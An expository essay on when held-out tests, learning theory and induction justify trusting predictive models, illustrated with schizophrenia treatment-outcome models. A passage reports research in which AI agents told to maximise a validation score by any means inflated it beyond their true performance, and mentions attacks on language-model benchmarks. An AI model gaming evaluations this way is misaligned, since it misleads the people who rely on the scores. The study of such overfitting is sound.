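# Generalisation beyond the training data as a condition for trusting a learned predictive model

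## What it means to rely on a learned model

A learned predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and that people then apply to new ones. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and email services use them to pick out spam. A person chooses the rule's general form and supplies examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the rule until its answers come close to the known ones. Users care about cases whose answers they do not have yet, often from a different place or year than the examples. Machine learning researchers say that a model generalises when it stays accurate on unseen cases. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers have all worked on whether generalisation justifies trusting a model, and what it justifies trusting the model for.

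A doctor who prescribes an antipsychotic cannot tell beforehand whether the patient will do well on it, so treatment proceeds by trial and error. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025) built models that used what a clinic can record at the start to predict how a patient would be doing three months later. They did this separately in two drug trials, one of 594 people with long-established schizophrenia (average age 41) and the other of 323 people in a first episode of psychosis (average age 26).

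### Fitting and testing a model

Each patient supplies a pair (x, y), where x is a list of 91 facts, including symptom ratings, memory scores, employment, and the drug and dose. The outcome y might be whether the patient's symptoms meet the criteria for remission at three months. A model is a function f that turns x into a prediction f(x). Researchers decide in advance which functions the algorithm can choose from. Coutts and colleagues allowed only weighted sums, so the algorithm gives each fact a weight, and the model predicts remission if the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how bad it is to predict f(x) when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Fitting the model means searching for a function with low average loss on the examples.

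The choice of y matters because "response" to a drug has no natural boundary. Coutts and colleagues used a 25% drop in symptom score as one of their outcomes, whereas *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* counts a depressed patient as a responder only after a drop of at least 50%, on a different scale. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, objects to the more basic habit of assuming that a person's response to a drug is a stable and predictable trait. Everyone in the two schizophrenia trials was taking an antipsychotic, so even a perfect f would identify only the patients who are well after three months on a drug, some of whom might have recovered without it.

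Any conclusion about patients outside the sample requires an assumption about where the sample came from. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan state the usual assumption that the examples are random draws from a probability distribution P. For the drug model, P describes how often each combination of facts and outcome occurs among the patients from whom the trial recruited.

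- The error on the sample is (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average loss over the n patients in hand.
- The risk is R_P(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], the average loss over all the patients that P could produce.

Anyone with the data can compute the model's error on the sample, but they can only estimate its risk, which is the average error over the distribution the sample came from. If the clinic that uses the model draws its patients from another distribution, Q, the relevant risk is R_Q(f), the average error over Q.

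A deliberately stupid rule shows how far apart R_P and R_Q can lie. In the first-episode trial 67.8% of patients were in remission at three months, so a rule that predicts remission for everybody errs on about 32% of them. In the established-schizophrenia trial only 30.5% were in remission, and the identical rule errs on about 70%. The rule has not changed. Risk belongs to a function and a distribution together, which is why the phrase "the accuracy of the model" is incomplete until someone adds "on whom". (Coutts and colleagues avoid this particular trap by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates among patients who remitted and patients who did not. The stupid rule gets 50% on that measure in either trial, the same as a coin.)

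Error on the sample tends to understate the risk, since the algorithm chose f to make that error small. The standard remedy is to estimate the risk on data kept out of the fitting. This leaves fewer patients to learn from, and, as Grote and colleagues stress, a researcher who compares several candidates on the test data and keeps the best has made the test part of the fitting. Coutts and colleagues held out each tenth of the patients in turn to test models developed on the other nine tenths, and they kept 83 patients at seven sites out of this rotation entirely. Their remission model for established schizophrenia reached a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in the rotation and 72.6% on those 83. How firm a guarantee such a figure gives is a question for statistical theory, and the guarantee applies only to P.

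### The next patient, the distant patient and the reasons

A psychiatrist using the remission model may trust its predictions for new patients from the source that supplied the training data, its predictions for patients from elsewhere, or the reasons that come with the output. Such a reason might be that a patient's outlook is poor because of a low score on a timed symbol-copying test. People easily move from one kind of trust to another, and the drug case shows that they should not.

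A model can succeed in the setting where it was developed and fail elsewhere. The rule that always predicts remission is a simple example, and *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* reports the same pattern for real models of antipsychotic treatment, which were highly accurate within the trial that produced them but no better than chance in other trials. Coutts and colleagues' models of remission carried over better. The model built on patients with established schizophrenia scored 69.0% in that group and 63.5% among first-episode patients, while the model built on first-episode patients scored 62.4% in that group and 65.7% among patients with established schizophrenia. Their models of a 25% drop in symptoms, fitted to the same patients, did not carry over.

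A model's forecasts can also hold up in new patients when its leading predictors look implausible. Coutts and colleagues fitted another set of models to predict the symptom score itself. The first-episode model's predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.44 in its own trial and more strongly in the other trial, probably because patients there changed less, so their initial severity already predicted much of their later score. One of its four leading predictors was post-traumatic stress disorder, which only one of the 323 first-episode patients had, and Coutts and colleagues attributed its appearance to statistical noise. The matching model from the other trial had eight leading predictors and shared none of the four, although its total symptom score includes two of them as components. However good the forecasts, a doctor would have weak grounds for reading either list as an account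 of what governs recovery.

An accurate explanation of a forecast does not make the forecast accurate. When the outcome was the percentage change in symptoms, the model for established schizophrenia had a correlation of only 0.15. The model was still a weighted sum, so the doctor could have read off its weights and correctly explained how they produced a poor forecast.

More surprisingly, the first-episode remission model had a balanced accuracy of 53.5%, barely above chance, among patients on quetiapine in its own trial, but 65.7% across the whole of the other trial. The quetiapine figure is rough because the group had only 65 patients. But it suggests that even trusting the model for "the next patient from the same source" means relying on an average, which may be misleading for the group that patient belongs to.

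The phrase "the reasons" is also ambiguous. A stated reason can be a claim that a fact drove the model's output or that it drives the patient's illness. The weight on post-traumatic stress is correct as a claim about the model but very likely wrong as a claim about patients. Researchers call stated reasons faithful when they match what determined the output, and even faithfulness is hard to establish for models more complex than a weighted sum.

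### Predictive validity

Psychologists encountered these distinctions when testing people. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on hiring, advises comparing applicants' test scores with their later success at work to infer the test's value "under similar future conditions". Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the idea its standard form. To study predictive validity, an investigator gives a test, later obtains an independent measure of the outcome of interest, and correlates the two. In their example, an employer doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but a score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

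For a learned model, predictive validity is how well its outputs match outcomes that were not used to fit it. The 69.0% from rotated patients and the 63.5% from the other trial both measure it under different conditions, so each figure should be reported with its conditions. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with a test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The coefficient and a description of the sample and procedure adequately report the test's predictive validity. It makes no sense to ask for another interpretation of the coefficient, because nobody has interpreted it yet.

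Anyone who adds that X measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. They could check whether X also tracks acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, and whether it is unrelated to vocational aims, as it should be if ambition is not involved. Cronbach and Meehl call this work construct validation. By the same standard, the remission model's 69.0% accuracy can be reported without construct validation, but the claim that the model "detects treatment resistance" would need evidence other than an accuracy score.

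They still thought constructs mattered in practice. A counsellor, they point out, has to forecast behaviour in situations where nobody has measured a correlation, and must then rely on accumulated knowledge of what the test measures. This is an argument that prediction in new settings requires some understanding. The remission models are a small piece of evidence against it, since they generalised modestly from one trial to the other although nobody had established what they measure.

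### Reliance and trust

To rely on a model is to act on its output. A psychiatrist relies on the remission model when its forecast of a poor response leads them to start clozapine, the drug for patients whom the usual antipsychotics do not help, early. Trust is reliance that the person thinks is warranted. A doctor may rely on the model without trusting it, if they follow it only because hospital policy requires it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Experimental work cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that task complexity changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

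Philosophers usually treat trust as reliance plus some further factor (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). For the philosopher Annette Baier, the sign of that factor is that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. A bad forecast, like a broken alarm clock, seems to disappoint the person relying on it rather than betray them, so trust in a predictive model can be understood as reliance. One part of the philosophical account does apply to models, which is that trust normally has the form "A trusts B to do X". The statement "I trust this model" leaves out what the model is trusted to do.

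In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2020) base their account of trust on what a model is trusted to do, which they call a contract. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, and a user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring the user's trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring the trust again. If a psychiatrist trusts a model that predicts remission because of its attractive display, replacing the model with a coin toss behind the same display will not change that trust. The trust was therefore unwarranted, even if the original model was good.

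On this account, a user's trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. The user may follow the model's actual reasoning and find that it agrees with what they already consider sound, or may rely on its test results. Relying on test results is in effect trusting the tests, and that trust is warranted only to the extent that the test cases resemble the cases the model will face in use.

There is less agreement about what counts as relying well on a model. Under a definition that Raees and Papangelis favour, users must tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference, so a doctor who follows every output is merely complying, even when the results are good. That seems too strict for a doctor who has no independent way to spot the errors and whose own guesses are worse than the model's. But accepting advice without checking it is a real danger, especially for the model's reasoning.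 According to research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less.

### Why people ask for interpretable models

By the mid-2010s, many machine learning papers offered "interpretable" models, roughly meaning models that a person can understand, and cited trust as the reason for wanting them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed this literature and identified five motives for seeking interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He argued that all five involve a mismatch between a model's score on test data and the consequences of using it in the world. The score is computed only from predictions and correct answers, so people who also ask for an explanation must want something that the score leaves out.

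People who want interpretable models want them for different reasons, one of which is trust. If trust means confidence that the model predicts accurately, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy without being interpretable. Anyone who wants interpretability for the sake of trust must therefore mean something else by it. Lipton considers several other meanings: feeling at ease with a model one understands, confidence that it will serve the real aim and not just the training objective, and willingness to hand over control. Willingness to hand over control depends on where the model makes errors as well as how many it makes. If a model errs only where doctors also err, relying on it adds no mistakes, but a doctor needs to supervise a model that misses easy cases.

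Relying on a model to identify causes requires more than a good fit, because fitting picks up any association that lowers the loss, and an unobserved third factor may cause both x and y. Examining the model can suggest a causal hypothesis, which scientists then have to test by experiment. Transferability also requires more than a good test score, because the usual random split into training and test data checks performance on only one distribution, and using the model may itself change that distribution.

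Lipton illustrates that last point with a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the data because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If hospitals used the model to decide who gets aggressive treatment, however, those patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low. The prediction was accurate on P even though asthma itself did not lower the risk, and it would not have stayed accurate once the model was deployed.

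A doctor may also want information beyond the forecast, such as similar past cases. A court may want assurance that a risk score does not discriminate by race, which high accuracy does not provide.

Simple models do not satisfy all of these at once either. Lipton notes that the weight on vaccination in a linear model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age or infancy. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), he added that linear models are no better than neural networks at separating essential correlations from spurious ones. He advised saying which kind of interpretability one means and what it is for.

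It is good advice, and the case for keeping the motives apart as ideas seems to me-free of serious objection.

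## What a test on held-out data guarantees

The remission model for established schizophrenia scored 72.6% on 83 patients whose data were not used to develop it. Those patients may have been unusually easy to predict, in which case the model's accuracy over the whole of P is lower. Statisticians can calculate how far a test score is likely to differ from that accuracy by chance, provided that nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model.

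Suppose that a finished function f arrives from elsewhere, and a tester then draws n new cases at random from P. On each case f is right or wrong, so the test works like n tosses of a biased coin whose bias is f's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the probability that the measured accuracy lies at least e away from the true one:

Pr(|measured − true| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

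With n = 1,000 and e = 0.05, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5, and 2 exp(−5) is about 0.013. In a test on 1,000 cases, there is therefore at most about a 1.3% chance that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by five percentage points or more. The formula does not depend on how f works, so it applies equally to a weighted sum, a large neural network or any other predictor. Halving e while keeping the same bound requires four times as many cases.

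For 83 patients, the formula gives a margin of about 15 points at 95% confidence. This is conservative because the formula covers every possible accuracy; the usual approximation for accuracies near 70% gives about 10 points. Balanced accuracy is usually less certain than plain accuracy because it depends on two smaller groups. The 72.6% is therefore compatible with a true figure in the low sixties.

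Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only before the tester draws the cases. If a laboratory builds 10,000 worthless models, each right half the time, and tests each on its own 1,000 fresh cases, about nine will score 55% or more by luck. Those nine scores are all wrong by at least five points, although every test met the guarantee beforehand. The 1.3% applies to the testing procedure. To turn it into confidence about one particular model, the tester needs some idea of how often the models that reach the test are any good.

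### When the data also choose the function

Fitting violates the condition that f is chosen independently of the sample, because it uses the sample to choose f from many candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard correction. Each candidate has a small chance of a misleading score, and the chance that at least one score is misleading is no greater than the sum of those chances. For M candidates listed before anyone sees the data, the bound becomes 2M exp(−2ne²).

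With a million candidates, the bound rises from 0.013 to roughly 13,000, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bringing it back to 0.013 requires raising 2ne² from 5 to 5 + ln(1,000,000), or about 18.8, which takes about 3,760 cases. The required sample grows less than fourfold because it increases only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The bound covers all the candidates at once, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks.

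A perfect score gives a stronger guarantee. A candidate with true error rate r gets all n cases right with probability at most exp(−rn). If one of the million candidates gets all 1,000 cases right, its true error rate is below about 1.8%, with the same 1.3% risk of being misled.

Most algorithms search an infinite list of candidates, since a weight can take any value. Learning theorists therefore count the different ways the candidates can label a given sample. The variety of those labellings is the capacity of the class. One measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of suitably placed points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three suitably placed points in a plane in all eight ways, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen. Zhao notes that weighted sums of d facts with a threshold have a VC dimension of d + 1, which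 is 92 for a remission model that uses 91 facts.

Once the number of patients exceeds the VC dimension, the number of labellings a type of model can produce grows much more slowly than the number of conceivable ones. For 600 patients, weighted sums of 91 facts can produce at most about 10¹¹⁵ of the 10¹⁸¹ conceivable labellings. Even if we generously assume that the list of possible labellings was fixed in advance, the margin at 95% assurance is about 47 points, which is useless when a coin already scores 50%. Nearly all the assurance about such a model must therefore come from held-out patients.

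A model can have high capacity even with few adjustable weights. Zhao's example is the rule that labels x by the sign of sin(ax). It has one adjustable number, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a wave with a high enough frequency can match any labelling of well-chosen points. Grote and colleagues illustrate the general idea of capacity by noting that moving one data point hardly changes the best-fitting straight line but can greatly change the best-fitting polynomial of degree five. When capacity is too large for the sample, the algorithm can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the data.

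Capacity bounds of this kind give little information about large neural networks. The bound Zhao derives for a simple type of network is informative only when there are at least about as many training cases as weights. Many networks have far more weights than training cases and can fit random labels perfectly, yet they do well on new cases with real labels. A held-out test avoids this problem because it evaluates a single function that was fixed before the test.

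### Using one test set many times

When a researcher keeps adjusting a model in response to its test scores, the model and the test set are no longer independent, as Allouah and Duchi explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). Hoeffding's inequality then no longer applies directly, even if the researcher never sees a single test case.

One way to account for repeated use of a test set is to count the final models its feedback could have led to. Suppose the researcher learns only whether each new model beat the previous best. After twenty models, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, about a million, each leading to a final model. The guarantee must therefore cover as many models as if the researcher had listed a million candidates in advance. A test set of 1,000 cases that gives firm assurance about a single model chosen beforehand gives weaker assurance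 about the final model chosen this way.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this kind of count to AI agents doing machine learning research. With 5,000 test cases, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin was 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, when about 14 million histories were possible. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a similar scheme for AI systems that modify themselves. The system learns only whether each change passed, and the method divides the permitted error among all possible histories of decisions.

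Numerical scores can leak more information about the test set. When each of k models is chosen using earlier scores, keeping the scores accurate requires, in the worst case, a test set that grows with √k. For models chosen in advance, it grows only with log k. Going from a hundred models to a million multiplies √k by 100 and log k by 3. A leaderboard that shows only convincing new records brings the required growth back to log k, but Allouah and Duchi prove that this protection fails when a benchmark has enough separate criteria, because many more models can then be the best on at least one criterion. They also simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks. When the feedback covered tasks separately, the attacker's model came first on the reused cases but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the feedback was one combined score.

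Ordinary reuse of a test set seems to do much less harm than a deliberate attack on it. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose their training settings using either the test set or separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated the average score for all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.1 and 2.8 points, but in 35 of them the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The top-ranked model on each benchmark stayed the same, provided that all the models compared were tuned the same way. Each choice was among only 30 randomly drawn settings, so the experiment gives little evidence about long searches guided by feedback.

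Bertran and colleagues studied long searches, some of several hundred steps, and found that scores on the reused data stayed close to scores on untouched data in all eight tasks. They attribute this to successful recipes being short. A fresh agent given the recipe in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the original model, within a 5% tolerance, in 38 of 41 cases, and few distinct recipes fit into so little text. But when they gave agents the validation cases themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means, the score was more than 10% better than on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reusing data seems fairly safe when people are looking for a better model, but much less safe when they are only trying to raise the score.

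### What the data cannot establish

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The test cases are independent draws.
- They come from one unchanging source, which also supplies the cases on which people will use the model.
- Nobody used them to select the model.

A test score doesn't show whether anyone used the test set to select the model, but other evidence can help. Bertran and colleagues asked fresh agents to reproduce models from short recipes. The agents failed on all 38 inflated checkpoints and on only six of the 64 others. Testing the model on new cases would also expose an inflated score.

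Data can reveal some failures of independence, such as duplicate patients or errors that cluster by hospital, but no finite sample can prove that the draws were independent. Dependence can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a test uses 1,000 scans from 100 patients, and the model is either right on all of a patient's scans or wrong on all of them. The test then has only 100 independent cases, and for e = 0.05 the bound is 2 exp(−0.5), about 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

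The assumption that the source of the data will not change is the hardest to support. A tester can detect changes between last year's patients and this year's, but has no data on next year's. *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* distinguishes three kinds of generalisation (from seen to unseen data, from training to application, and from a sample to a population) and argues that each requires further assumptions. For example, a claim that a model reads chest X-rays better than radiologists depends on whether the test images resemble those that radiologists see in a normal year.

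### Hume's problem and the no-free-lunch theorem

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic alone cannot justify it, because a pattern could stop tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because treating past patterns as evidence for tomorrow's already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that even someone who grants that the future will resemble the past must still choose the respects in which it will.

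In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert expressed the logical half of this argument mathematically in his no-free-lunch theorem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, each tasty or not. Someone who has tried six kinds must predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two can turn out in four ways, and any pair of predictions is right about both kinds in one case, about exactly one kind in two cases, and about neither in the fourth. Averaged over the four cases, every learner is right half the time, whether it extends the pattern in the first six kinds or predicts the opposite.

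The general proof also works by counting. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, among all functions that agree with the data, equally many assign each possible label to an unseen case. The theorem excludes cases from the training data. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that researchers usually do not want to measure the ability to reproduce a training set.

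All of this is consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. If every labelling were equally likely, held-out tests would still work, and with a large set of possible cases the measured accuracy would nearly always be near 50%. A researcher could then keep generating functions until one passed the test, but, as Ebtekar and colleagues observe, that function would do no better than chance on any case outside the training and test sets.

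### Guarantees relative to a model class

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this because the average gives every target function equal weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible: after any number of examples, the next label is still equally likely to be either value. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another weighting must justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that his own weighting also needs a justification, which he has not given. Their reply seems right. A weaker result still holds, which is that any method working from data alone fails in some situations where another method would succeed. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

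Their positive proposal starts from the fact that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class of candidate functions. The user supplies the class, which carries the bias. With M candidates and n cases drawn independently from one source, an algorithm that picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the sample has an expected risk at most √(ln M / 2n) above that of the best candidate in the class. For a million candidates and 3,760 cases, this is about four percentage points. A perverse algorithm that picks the candidate with the most errors approaches the risk of the worst candidate at the same rate. Relative to a given class, the algorithm that minimises errors is therefore better justified than the one that maximises them.

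Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. Someone defending the remission model has to defend claims about patients and symptom scores, but does not have to defend the uniformity of nature. However, those claims usually rest on earlier inductions with their own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the regress remains. Sterkenburg acknowledges the same limit in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), where he says that no class has an absolute justification.

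The best candidate in a class may also be bad. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around after 18. A function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess, f(x) = x, gives 0 for 0, but x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same data and gives 9 for 0. Each function belongs to a class of only 361 candidates. A small class keeps the score on the sample close to the true accuracy, but the theory doesn't identify which class contains a good function. Choosing classes that worked on earlier problems doesn't solve this problem, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems.

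For a user, though, the choice of class is less worrying than the assumption that future cases will come from P. A held-out test measures how accurate the chosen function is on P, so nobody has to justify the class beforehand. If the class was a poor choice, the score will probably be poor too. The test doesn't check whether future cases will come from P, so Hume's problem still matters in practice for that assumption.

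### Predictions about unstable targets

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky argue that every use of a model combines two inductions. The model generalises from its training data, and a person predicts that the cases in use will resemble the test data. If the person's prediction fails, the test score no longer supports the model's generalisation. It is circular to defend the prediction by saying that all the cases are independent draws from one distribution, since that is also a claim about cases nobody has observed.

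They are most concerned with two kinds of target. Some are inaccessible, such as the climate of the deep past, which scientists reconstruct from ice cores and tree rings. Others are unstable because an adversary changes them to defeat the model. They argue that no one can show that a model will be reliable in either situation. The most anyone can justify is that a choice of method is optimal, meaning that it does about as well as any available alternative.

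The philosopher Gerhard Schurz studied a strategy that averages the predictions of several methods, giving more weight to those with better records. After n rounds with m methods, its success rate trails that of the best single method by at most 1.78 √(ln m / n), given a suitable measure of success. For ten methods and 1,000 rounds, the shortfall is at most about 8.5 percentage points. The proof needs no assumption about where the cases come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks them. But the bound is only relative to the best method, so if all ten do badly, the average may do badly too.

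Ebtekar and colleagues give a similar answer to the no-free-lunch theorem. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight, and they measure length relative to the information already available. A rival method can predict better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. No computer can carry out the full method. This result, too, guarantees only that the method won't do much worse than accessible rivals, not that its predictions will be accurate.

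Spelda and Stritecky's argument is convincing against anyone who treats a test score as proof of future reliability. It is a weaker objection to a clinic that has good reason to expect similar patients next month, because the circularity in justifying induction affects every forecast, including the doctor's own. They recommend keeping public records of how methods perform after deployment. This works for the remission model, because a clinic can check its forecasts after three months. A reconstruction of an ancient climate may never be checked this way, in which case its justification rests on present-day data and the assumption that the past resembled the present.

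## Overfitting and why it undermines explanations

A model with too much capacity for its sample can overfit. *What is overfitting?* distinguishes two definitions of the term. On the first, a model overfits when its error on the sample is much lower than its risk. The modeller decides how large a gap to tolerate, partly by judging how noisy the data are. On the second, a model overfits when it is needlessly complex, meaning that a simpler model would have predicted new cases better. This definition needs a measure of simplicity, and people disagree about which to use.

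Textbook cases of overfitting usually satisfy both definitions, but a model can satisfy only one. A neural network that makes no errors on its training data and errs on 5% of new cases has a gap of five percentage points, but it is not needlessly complex if every simpler model errs on at least 8% of new cases. A complicated rule that errs on 10% of cases both inside and outside the sample has no gap, but it is needlessly complex if a simpler rule errs on 8%.

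### Two curves and three measurements

Suppose a drug's true benefit y equals its dose x. A researcher measures the benefit at three doses, with some error, and obtains (0, 0), (1, 1.3) and (2, 1.9). The parabola through all three points, y = 1.65x − 0.35x², has zero error on this sample, but at x = 4, where the true benefit is 4, it predicts 1.0. It also peaks at x = 2.36, so anyone who trusted the curve would report that raising the dose further reduces the benefit. The straight line with the smallest total squared error, roughly y = 0.12 + 0.95x, misses all three points but predicts 3.9 at x = 4.

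If the middle measurement had been 0.7, as far below the truth as 1.3 is above it, the parabola would have bent the other way.

| | Middle value 1.3 | Middle value 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 1.65x − 0.35x² | 0.45x + 0.25x² |
| Parabola's prediction at x = 4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Slope of the line | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Line's prediction at x = 4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The parabola's prediction at x = 4 is 3y₀ − 8y₁ + 6y₂, where y₀, y₁ and y₂ are the three measurements. An error of 0.3 in y₁ therefore shifts the prediction by 2.4. The line's prediction gives y₁ a weight of only one third, so the same error shifts it by 0.1.

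A dose of 4 lies outside the range of the data, so both overfitting and extrapolation contribute to the parabola's failure there. But the parabola also does worse than the line inside the range. Suppose the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the researcher measures again at the same three doses. The parabola's mean squared error rises from 0 on the original data to an expected 0.123 on the new data, while the line's rises from 0.027 to 0.096. The parabola overfits by both definitions, because it has the larger gap between the two errors and the simpler line predicts the new data better.

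Noise can change the line too. The middle measurement doesn't affect its slope, but only because the middle dose is the average of the three doses. If the last measurement had been 2.3, the slope would have been 1.15.

### From a fitted curve to an explanation

Both parabolas invite explanations. With 1.3 in the middle, a researcher might say that the drug becomes toxic at high doses, and with 0.7 that it works properly only once enough of it has built up in the blood. Neither effect exists. The argument against such explanations runs as follows:

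1. An explanation drawn from a fitted model cites features of the fitted function, such as its bend or its peak.
2. In an overfitted model, some of these features come from noise.
3. Noise reflects no dependence in the world.
4. Explanations that cite those features are therefore unsupported.

Overfitting undermines explanations of the drug's effects, but not explanations of the fitted function itself. If someone asks why the parabola gives 1.0 at x = 4, the negative coefficient on x² is the correct answer, even if the curve is overfitted. Overfitting becomes a problem once the researcher treats the bend as a fact about doses and benefits. Even then, there may be other evidence for a peak. A pharmacologist who already knows that the drug damages the liver at high doses has a reason to expect one, though the three measurements add very little to that reason.

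The claim that some features "come from noise" needs qualification, because noise affects every fitted number. The line's slope is 0.95 instead of 1 because the last measurement was 0.1 too low. The parabola's bend, however, consists entirely of measurement error. Its coefficient on x² is −0.35, calculated as (y₀ − 2y₁ + y₂)/2, which would be zero for any measurements that lie on a straight line. With errors of the size assumed above, this coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.37, so a bend of 0.35 in either direction is ordinary when the true relationship is a straight line.

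Yet both parabolas rise by an average of 0.95 per unit of dose between 0 and 2, exactly as the line does. An overfitted function can contain a sound feature among worthless ones, so each feature has to be judged separately. The researcher can't do this from the three points alone, because a parabola that passes through every point leaves no residual error from which to estimate the noise. Only further measurements would show how large the noise is.

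Noise can also determine which features an explanation includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to arise by chance. Post-traumatic stress probably entered the first-episode schizophrenia model through a similar chance correlation.

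Researchers can sometimes use background knowledge to spot these accidental patterns. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, gives the example of a correlation between indecision and confidence in one's own abilities, which psychologists would probably dismiss as spurious. But some fields have few established theories that limit what counts as plausible, and Syrjänen says their background knowledge has "accommodative plasticity". Researchers in such a field can find a sensible explanation for nearly any pattern, so having one is hardly any evidence that the pattern is real. The drug example is like this, since real drugs can be toxic and can build up slowly.

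The premise that noise reflects no dependence in the world is true only in a restricted sense. In *When a good fit can be bad*, Pitt and Myung discuss models of human cognition, where error comes from imprecise instruments, differences between participants and changes in one participant's performance over time. These errors all have causes, but they count as noise because they are unrelated to the x in the model. If an instrument always read too high at medium doses of a drug, its error would depend on x and recur in new data. A curve with a bend would then predict the instrument's next readings well, so it would not be overfitted, but explaining the bend as an effect of the drug would still be wrong. Overfitting is therefore only one way in which a fitted feature can mislead.

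Such explanations are therefore unsupported, but they may still be true. If the drug did become toxic at high doses, the first parabola would have the right shape by luck.

Better prediction also does not show that the simpler curve has the right shape. Suppose the true relation is slightly bent, with a coefficient of 0.2 on x². In repeated measurements at the same three doses, estimating a third coefficient adds 0.03 to the expected mean squared error, while leaving out the bend adds only about 0.009. The straight line therefore predicts better on average, and it continues to do so until the true coefficient reaches about 0.37. Someone whose aim is prediction may be right to use a curve even when they know its shape is wrong.

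### Akaike's criterion

Fitting the line instead of the parabola reduced the error on new data, but the researcher needs a way of making that choice without knowing the truth. In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed using a result that the statistician Akaike had published in 1973. In this setting a "model" M is a whole family of functions, such as all straight lines, and k is the number of adjustable parameters in the family. L(M) is the member of the family that makes the data most probable. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, gives the family the score

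log Pr(data | L(M)) − k

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under Akaike's assumptions, this is an unbiased estimate of the family's predictive accuracy, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. The correction is needed because the same data are used to select L(M) and to measure its fit. On average, each parameter improves the fit to the sample by about half a unit merely by adapting to noise, and worsens the fit to fresh data by the same amount. Subtracting one unit per parameter removes the difference.

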